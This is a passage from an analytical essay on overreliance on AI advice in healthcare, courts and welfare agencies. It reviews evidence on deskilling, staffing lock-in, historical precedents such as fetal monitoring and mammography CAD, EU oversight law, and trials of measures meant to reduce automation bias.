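Beginners instead risk never acquiring the skill. The little evidence from colonoscopy is encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025) reports that trainees taught with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those taught conventionally, but it compared only six doctors.

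So far, then, one study has found a fall in unaided detection and two have not. A clinic could check its own doctors by switching the AI off at intervals. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose tracking the change in unaided performance per unit of time:

drift = (unaided performance now − unaided performance earlier) / time elapsed

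A negative value over several tests would be a sign that it was becoming harder for the clinic to stop using the AI. Its developers have tried the measure only in a computer simulation, and the Polish study shows that a change in workload could easily produce the same result.

### Staffing and caseload

An organisation can become dependent on AI even if every employee keeps her skills. If a system cuts the work per case by a share *w* and managers use the whole saving to handle more cases or employ fewer people, then going back requires

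staff needed without the system = current staff / (1 − *w*)

Shenzhen's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, up from 495 the year before. If they worked the same hours, time per case fell by a third, and handling the new caseload at the old pace would take about 50% more judges. These estimates are calculated from the caseload figures and assume that the AI produced the whole gain.

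The starting figure of 495 cases per judge is also uncertain. China Daily reported in January 2025 that the city's 1,173 judges were handling nearly 600 cases each a year. If those judges now handle 744 cases each, keeping up the same output without the AI would take about 590 more judges if the old pace was 495 cases, but only about 280 if it was 600. Either number would be hard to recruit quickly. The court could instead let cases wait or ask judges to spend less time on each one.

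The same calculation applies to breast screening. In Sweden's MASAI trial, AI reduced the screen-reading workload by 44%. A programme that cut its reading staff by that much would have to increase its remaining staff by 79% to return to double reading, and radiologists take years to train.

Dependence on a system that works well becomes a problem if the system fails, the supplier raises its price, or a new version performs worse. Otherwise, few people would want to give up a benefit such as the extra cancer detection in MASAI. A programme that kept its radiologists and gave them other work in the time saved could move them back to screening, so the lock-in comes from how managers use that time.

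### Custom

Courts compare a doctor with her colleagues, so once most of them use a tool, she may have to justify working without it. She may start consulting it just to avoid that. Her use makes the tool more common and puts more pressure on the doctors who still work without it, so a tool can become standard even if many of its users doubt that it helps.

For present AI this is mostly conjecture. No study has measured how common a tool must be before doctors feel obliged to consult it. In the mock-juror experiment on the missed brain bleed, a radiologist who had used no AI fared better than one whose AI had found the bleed, so jurors did not seem to regard working without AI as a serious fault. The American Gastroenterological Association's 2025 guideline on colonoscopy also leaves the choice to doctors, as it made no recommendation on using AI (Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

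A guideline can make using a tool customary much faster than individual choices can, but it can also protect people who want to stop using one. If a professional body states that working with or without a tool is acceptable, a doctor who stops using it can cite that statement if sued.

### Data that seem to confirm the advice

An organisation that wants to know whether its system works usually checks its own records, which the system has helped to create. Suppose, with invented figures, that a child-protection agency scores 2,000 reports and labels half of them high-risk. The score does not predict danger, because 100 children in each half are in danger. The agency investigates 800 of the high-risk reports and 200 of the others, and an investigation always finds any danger that exists.

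| Score | Reports | Children in danger | Investigated | Danger recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | 1,000 | 100 | 800 | 80 |
| low | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 20 |

The agency's records now show four times as many endangered children in the high-score group, only because it investigated that group four times as often. If it trains a new model on these records and treats every uninvestigated family as safe, the new model will learn the same worthless distinction. In this example, an auditor could expose the mistake by comparing the share of investigations that found danger, which is 10% in both groups. That works only if the agency chose which reports to investigate at random within each group, but in practice caseworkers choose the ones that worry them most.

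The feedback can also make a good system look bad. Suppose a sepsis alert flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would become seriously ill without prompt treatment, and treatment prevents this in 30 of them. The records will show that only 10 of the 100 became seriously ill. A hospital might conclude that 90 of the alerts were false alarms, rather than 60, and a model retrained on those records would rate such patients as fairly low-risk.

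Deskilling could make AI look more useful than it is, even in a randomised trial. Doctors at the Polish clinics found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days with AI and 22.4% on days without it, an apparent gain of about 3 percentage points. But the same clinics had found them in 28.4% of patients before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues argue that some of the benefit reported in earlier trials might likewise come from doctors doing worse than usual when the AI was off. If so, a clinic that tested the software after adopting it would have a reason to keep it even if detection had never risen above its original rate. The Polish figures can't establish this, because the 3-point gain could be due to chance and the doubts described above apply to the earlier rate.

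### Electronic fetal monitoring

Electronic fetal monitors became customary before anyone had tested them properly. The monitor continuously records a baby's heart rate during labour, and staff look for patterns that might mean the baby is short of oxygen. The older method is to listen to the heartbeat at regular intervals. Commercial monitors appeared in the late 1960s, but the first randomised trial followed only in 1976. By 1980 American hospitals were using monitors in 45% of labours, and by 2002 in about 85%.

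Alfirevic, Devane and colleagues (2017) combined 13 trials, with over 37,000 women, in a Cochrane review of continuous monitoring of the baby's heart rate during labour. Compared with listening at intervals, continuous monitoring did not significantly reduce baby deaths or cerebral palsy, a lasting disorder of movement that can follow a lack of oxygen at birth. It did halve the rate of seizures in newborns, which were rare in both groups. Women with continuous monitoring were 63% more likely to have a caesarean.

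Doctors had good reason to fear lawsuits if they stopped using the monitor. Parents of children with cerebral palsy can bring very large claims, and the monitor leaves a recording that an expert can reinterpret years later, knowing how the child fared. A hospital without a recording has to explain why it didn't use the usual equipment. Obstetricians may also face ruin if they wait too long to operate, whereas they get little blame for an unnecessary caesarean.

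Experience also seems to confirm the monitor's warnings. Nelson, Dambrosia and colleagues (1996), in *Uncertain Value of Electronic Fetal Monitoring in Predicting Cerebral Palsy*, found that only about 2 in 1,000 babies of normal weight with certain worrying patterns developed cerebral palsy. If doctors performed a caesarean after each of 1,000 such traces, about 998 of the children would not have the disorder, and each of those operations could look like a rescue. Some might be, but the trials found no overall reduction in cerebral palsy.

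Litigation is not the only reason hospitals keep using continuous fetal monitoring. A nurse can watch several traces on a central screen, but to listen at intervals she has to visit each woman repeatedly. A hospital that has staffed its wards around the screens would need more nurses to return to listening at intervals. Nobody has cleanly separated the effects of lawsuits, staffing and sincere belief in the monitor.

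Current AI systems put similar legal pressure on staff. The permanent record of an AI's flag can count against a radiologist who rejected it, and both technologies make staff more likely to intervene. But most AI systems supply an interpretation, whereas staff must interpret a fetal monitor's measurements themselves. Some AI systems also have better evidence behind them than fetal monitors ever had, so the history of monitoring is a warning about systems that hospitals adopt before such evidence exists.

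### Computer-aided detection in mammography

The closest precedent for radiology AI is an earlier product of the same kind, computer-aided detection for mammography. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first system in 1998. The software marked suspicious areas for a radiologist to check, and Medicare soon began paying extra for mammograms read with it. *How Widely Is Computer-Aided Detection Used in Screening and Diagnostic Mammography?* (Rao, Levin and colleagues, 2010) found that the technology was used in 39% of Medicare screening mammograms in 2004 and 74% in 2008.

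Unfavourable evidence appeared during that rise. Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, studied about 429,000 mammograms at 43 American facilities, seven of which had adopted the software. After adoption, radiologists correctly cleared 87.2% of women without cancer, down from 90.2%, and biopsies rose by nearly 20%. Cancer detection did not clearly improve.

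*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) examined mammograms from 2003 to 2009, a later period in which the software and the radiologists might have improved. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers in about 496,000 mammograms read with the software and 87.3% in about 130,000 read without it. The share of women without cancer whom they correctly cleared was almost the same. The comparisons were observational, so the facilities that bought the software may have differed from the rest, but two large studies had now found no improvement in accuracy from software that Medicare was paying for.

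The software did better as a substitute for a second reader. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) ran a trial with about 31,000 women in Britain, where two people normally read each mammogram (*Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography*). One reader with the software found 87.2% of the cancers, and two readers without it found 87.7%. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so the software had no second reader to replace and its marks just gave the radiologist more to check.

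American facilities kept using computer-aided detection software anyway after both large studies. Keen and colleagues (2018) surveyed facilities with digital mammography and found that about nine in ten used the software in both 2008 and 2016. In 2017 Medicare folded the extra payment for it into the standard price of a mammogram. After that, a facility earned nothing extra by using the software, but it also saved little by switching off something it had already bought.

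Current AI differs from the older products most in accuracy, and since the MASAI trial, the failure of those products is a poor argument against the newer ones. How hospitals buy AI has changed less, since they often get it from the company that supplies their electronic records. A product bundled with the records system can stay for years without anyone deciding that it is worth having.

### Institutions that stopped

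Some institutions have dropped advisory systems, usually after an obvious failure or outside pressure. In 2017 the Illinois child-protection agency ended a program that had rated over 4,000 children as having at least a 90% chance of death or serious injury within two years. The program had also given no useful warning about some children who did die. Its ratings were so implausible that officials could distrust them without a trial. Caseworkers were still investigating families themselves, so the agency still had people who could do the job after the program ended.

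Oregon stopped using a child-protection score in 2022, shortly after the Associated Press reported concerns about racial disparities in the similar Allegheny tool. The state moved its hotline staff to a structured questionnaire, so they still had a common procedure to follow. They could also cite it if something went wrong, and this protection from blame may have been as important as the help with decisions.

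In Poland, a constitutional ruling ended the profiling of unemployed people at every job office at once, so no counsellor or manager had to take responsibility for dropping the system.

Hospitals can act faster if someone has the authority to switch a system off. The University of Michigan's hospital deactivated Epic's sepsis alert in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the model was producing spurious alerts (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*). A committee responsible for the hospital's AI could make the decision without asking each doctor to ignore the warnings.

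In all four cases, staff could still do the work without the system, and a court, an agency or a committee made the decision to withdraw it for everyone. None of the systems had allowed managers to cut staff the way a labour-saving reader or drafting tool might. The failures were also visible, which made them easier to act on than a lack of benefit, as with the older mammography software. Four cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, and withdrawals that attract attention may differ from those that happen quietly.

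Norway's colonoscopy trial is unusual because researchers measured doctors' performance after the AI was removed. The clinics had planned the removal from the start and had recorded each doctor's performance before introducing the AI. They needed that record to tell whether the doctors had returned to their earlier level.

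## What has been tried to reduce overreliance

Reliance is hard to undo, so it makes sense to prevent it. Lawmakers have mostly tried to do this by requiring a person to stay in charge. Researchers have tested changes to how people see advice and to what they earn for thinking independently.

### A legal duty to keep a person in charge

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known duty of this kind. Its current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used in employment, education and law enforcement. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it, which the article calls automation bias.

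This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force six days earlier and postponed it. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. So there is no evidence yet on whether the duty works.

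Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that it puts responsibility in the right place. The company that provides the system must make overseers aware of automation bias, but many of the causes lie in the organisation that uses the system. That organisation must choose competent overseers, but it also controls their workload and what happens to them when they disagree with the system. A provider might comply by displaying a warning, even if the hospital that bought the system still demanded written reasons for every override. Awareness alone may achieve little in such a hospital. Polish job offices were sceptical of their profiling software, yet their counsellors rarely changed a profile.

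Enforcement will be difficult too. To prove that an overseer showed automation bias, a regulator would need to know the right decision, which is often unknown. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that even defining "effective" oversight remains a challenge. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias, and ask whether the law should regulate the risk itself and not just awareness of it. A regulator could do that by requiring organisations to measure how often their staff accept wrong advice.

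When software identifies people remotely, for example from their faces, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Countries can waive this for police and border authorities. A second person is more useful than a warning, but both people may make the same mistake if they have seen the software's match.

### When a score counts as the decision

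An older rule, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it seriously affects them. It makes exceptions for some contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. An organisation might hope to avoid the rule by having an employee sign each decision.

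In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered a dispute that began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score but kept the weighting secret, and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law, because the lender had made the decision but couldn't explain the score, which only SCHUFA could do.

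The Court of Justice held that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly", as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the ruling relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

The judgment gives organisations a reason to let staff depart from scores, since a person's signature may not be enough for a decision to count as human. However, the test concerns how strongly people draw on a score, not how accurate the score is, so lenders who always followed an excellent score would meet it as easily as lenders who always followed a worthless one. An organisation might also try to protect itself with a few token overrides, which would not improve its decisions.

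### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, thinks that laws requiring human oversight can do harm. He reviewed 41 policies on the oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make faulty tools look acceptable because the public believes someone is catching the errors. In 2025 he told the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

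Green proposes replacing this with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan through a democratic process.

The best reply is that people can oversee algorithms under the right conditions. When a technical fault distorted the scores shown to Allegheny County's call screeners, they overrode many of the errors, as Green accepts. In Dane County, the judge made better bail decisions than the risk assessment instrument would have made alone. The failures in Poland may therefore show that five-minute interviews and logged justifications prevent effective oversight, not that oversight can't work. Abolishing the duty to oversee algorithms also wouldn't make agencies test their tools. Some might automate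 the decision and leave nobody to hear an objection.

Green could accept much of this, because he would allow human oversight wherever evidence supports it. His main disagreement with Article 14 is over agencies that don't yet have that evidence. He would make them wait, while Article 14 would let them use the tool with a person in charge. Waiting is safer when a tool could do serious harm and the existing decisions are tolerable. It prolongs harm when those decisions are bad, as they may be where judges jail many people who would have returned to court. Waiting can also prevent an agency from getting the evidence. Workers had to use a child-protection score on real reports before the Colorado experiment could show that it reduced injuries. Approving a limited trial first would address much of Green's concern and still let the agency gather evidence.

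### Deciding before seeing the advice

If early advice anchors people, they might do better if they answer before seeing it. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 American physicians, who had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Forty-three diagnosed each case using ordinary references and then saw an analysis from a customised GPT-4. The other 27 saw the analysis first. In both groups, the AI then compared its answers with the physician's and criticised both.

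Physicians scored 75% with ordinary references, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis, and 85% when they saw the analysis first. The 3-point gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for patients, those who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

The trial shows that deciding first can lower physicians' scores when the AI's advice is good. The AI alone scored 87%, so anything that made physicians follow it more closely was likely to raise their scores. The trial doesn't show whether deciding first protects people from wrong advice, because the researchers planted no errors and did not report separate results for cases where the AI was wrong. Physicians who decided first still revised their answers after seeing the AI's analysis, improving the diagnosis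 and next steps in 52 cases and making them worse in 12.

The physician's diagnoses could also anchor the AI's. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's first diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI had already received them, compared with 3% when it had not. A list that partly repeats the physician's diagnoses is a poor check on them. Developers could avoid this by having the AI produce its final answer before it receives the physician's.

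Deciding first may still be worthwhile for legal reasons, since mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. It also gives a hospital a record of clinicians' initial answers, which it needs to measure overreliance.

### Warnings about particular answers

A general warning leaves a doctor to work out which answers to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, reports a randomised trial of more specific help. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation.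 The ratings came from three other language models.

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, their scores on those cases were about 15 points higher. The overall score doesn't show whether the warnings also led physicians to reject some good recommendations.

The lights are also advice from AI, so the physicians may have deferred to several other models instead of the first, without thinking any harder. That would still help if the other models were right. However, the researchers had inserted the errors by hand, and models that had not made those mistakes could probably spot them. When a language model makes its own mistake, other models may share it because they learned from similar material. The light would then be green beside a wrong answer, which could make a doctor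 more confident in it. A trial using errors that ChatGPT made by itself would be a much better test.

### Explaining the advice

Explaining an AI's answer might help people notice a mistake or make the mistake more convincing. In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI (confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). A ranked list of five possible diagnoses raised it by only 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0). Radiologists were also far more likely to follow the list when its first answer was wrong.

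Part of the difference came from the accuracy of the advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, but the first answer on its list was right in only 65%. The step-by-step format kept its advantage when the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. The advantage was not significant when they included only cases where every format was entirely right or entirely wrong, though this left few cases to compare. A hospital therefore can't assume that adding reasons will reduce overreliance. It would need to test the format it intends to use, on cases that include the system's mistakes.

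### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that overreliance can be rational for the person who decides. Let *p* be the AI's chance of being right and *h* her own. She gains *g* for a right answer, loses *l* for a wrong one, and spends effort worth *e* if she works out the answer herself. Accepting the advice is worth *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l* to her, and solving the case is worth *hg* − (1 − *h*)*l* − *e*. She does better to accept when

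*p* ≥ *h* − *e* / (*g* + *l*)

Suppose that *g* + *l* is £10, the effort *e* costs her £1, and she would be right 80% of the time. She will accept advice from an AI that is right only 70% of the time. Having to justify an override adds to *e*, so she would accept advice from an even less accurate AI. Her choice is bad for the patient if a mistake harms him far more than it harms her. But effort matters too, and a hospital wouldn't want a specialist to spend an hour on every case for a tiny gain in accuracy.

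A bonus for solving a case correctly can remove the bias. In this example, the right bonus is *e*/*h*, or £1.25. A £3 bonus would overcorrect by making her refuse advice from any AI that was right less than 94% of the time.

Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses on 180 members of the public, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they could accept the AI's label or choose one themselves. The first group earned 6p for every right answer. The second earned 3p, plus a fixed 3p bonus for any image they classified correctly themselves. The third also earned 3p, with a 6p bonus available only when the AI had low confidence.

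| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| accepted the AI's label directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| answers that were right | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| answers that were right where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The targeted bonus helped most where human judgment was most useful. The fixed bonus encouraged people to choose "solve" and then enter the AI's label, and some participants admitted doing this for the money. In that group, people chose "solve" and entered the same label as the AI 45.4% of the time, compared with 17.3% without a bonus. Some of them must have reached that label on their own, but the fall in direct acceptance to 13.0% still overstates how much independent thinking the bonus produced.

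The targeted bonus also slowed people down. This group got an estimated 15.4 images right in five minutes (accuracy multiplied by images completed), compared with 16.3 without a bonus, but made about one fewer mistake. That could be a good trade for cancer diagnoses but not for routine paperwork. A hospital would need reliable confidence scores to target the bonus, and would have to learn the right answers later to pay it.

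In experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, paying people for accuracy reduced the harm from wrong AI advice but came nowhere near removing it. When the researchers reminded participants of the money before each film question, those with access to the usually wrong AI consulted it on an average of 4.53 of six questions instead of 5.27. Their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%, compared with 27% for people offered the same money without AI. In the final experiment, where the wrong answer appeared automatically and people couldn't avoid it, payment raised accuracy from 7% to 14%.

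*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that an accuracy bonus in a fact-checking task did not significantly reduce overreliance among people who had the AI's help. On items that the AI got wrong, the bonus raised the accuracy of people working alone from 61.4% to 67.1%. Extra effort may not help much if people spend it reading the AI's argument for a wrong answer.

### Changing the organisation's rules

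Bonuses don't change the legal and managerial pressures. Several other measures would change them directly, but most are proposals, and the table shows their predicted effects.

| Measure | Incentive it changes | Likely cost | Could people neglect good advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| legal protection for reasoned overrides | lowers the penalty for disagreeing | some injured patients lose claims | yes, if the protection is too generous |
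| audits of overrides and acceptances | makes agreeing as open to question as disagreeing | reviewers' time | unlikely, if reviewers also count good advice that staff rejected |
| planted test errors | gives staff a reason to check | lost time, and a risk to patients if an error slips through | yes, if staff become too suspicious |
| regular work without the system | makes it easier to decide without the advice | patients miss the system's benefits | yes, deliberately, while it is off |
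| expiry dates for mandates | makes those who want a mandate justify it | repeated evaluation | yes, if a useful mandate lapses |

A legislature could create a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. It could, for example, protect a doctor who overrides an AI after recording a sensible reason specific to the patient. In the brain-bleed experiment, 72.9% of mock jurors sided against a radiologist who had contradicted a correct AI, and 50% sided against one who had agreed with an incorrect AI. A safe harbour that cut the first figure to 50% would make both errors equally risky for her legally, so she could choose whichever answer was more likely to be right. If it cut the figure to 25%, overriding the AI would be legally safer unless the AI had more than a two-in-three chance of being right. Too much protection would therefore push her to reject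 good advice. A safe harbour also would not help a caseworker who worries more about her supervisor's reaction than about being sued.

Auditing cases in which caseworkers accepted the system's advice would help them, because their managers could no longer treat agreement as proof of good work. Reviewers should judge a random sample of these cases without seeing the advice or the decision, or they may defer to the system themselves. If each review took ten minutes, checking 200 cases would take about 33 hours. A hospital could spare that much staff time, but a sample of that size could easily miss a rare but deadly kind of error.

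Planting errors in a program's advice would show whether staff are checking it. Airport security already does something similar by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. A hospital would have to reveal each planted error before it could affect a patient's care, and watch for staff losing trust in the program's correct advice. Suppose a program is right on 950 of 1,000 scans, and planting errors raises the share of its real mistakes that radiologists catch from 20% to 50%. They would correct 15 more of its 50 mistakes. But if they also accepted 94% of its correct advice instead of 97%, they would get about 28 more scans wrong. The change could still be worthwhile if the 15 corrected mistakes were missed cancers and the 28 new errors led only to brief second looks.

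Regular unaided work could preserve skill and give the hospital a baseline for comparison. If a breast-screening programme read the scans of one woman in 20 without AI, and the Swedish trial's results applied, it would find about seven fewer cancers per 100,000 women screened in that round. Practising on old scans would avoid this loss but take up radiologists' time. It is unclear how much unaided work is enough. The Polish endoscopists' detection rate fell even though they had worked without AI on some days throughout.

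An expiry date would end a requirement to consult a system unless somebody showed that the requirement was still worth keeping. Staff could still use the system voluntarily, so a lapse would do less damage than a ban. Payments could also expire. Medicare kept paying extra for computer-aided mammography for a decade after a large study found no clear gain in cancer detection, and an expiry date would have forced someone to defend that payment much sooner. But the deadline would have to allow time for good evidence to appear. The Swedish screening trial needed two years of follow-up to count interval cancers, so a one-year limit could have ended a useful programme before anyone knew it worked.
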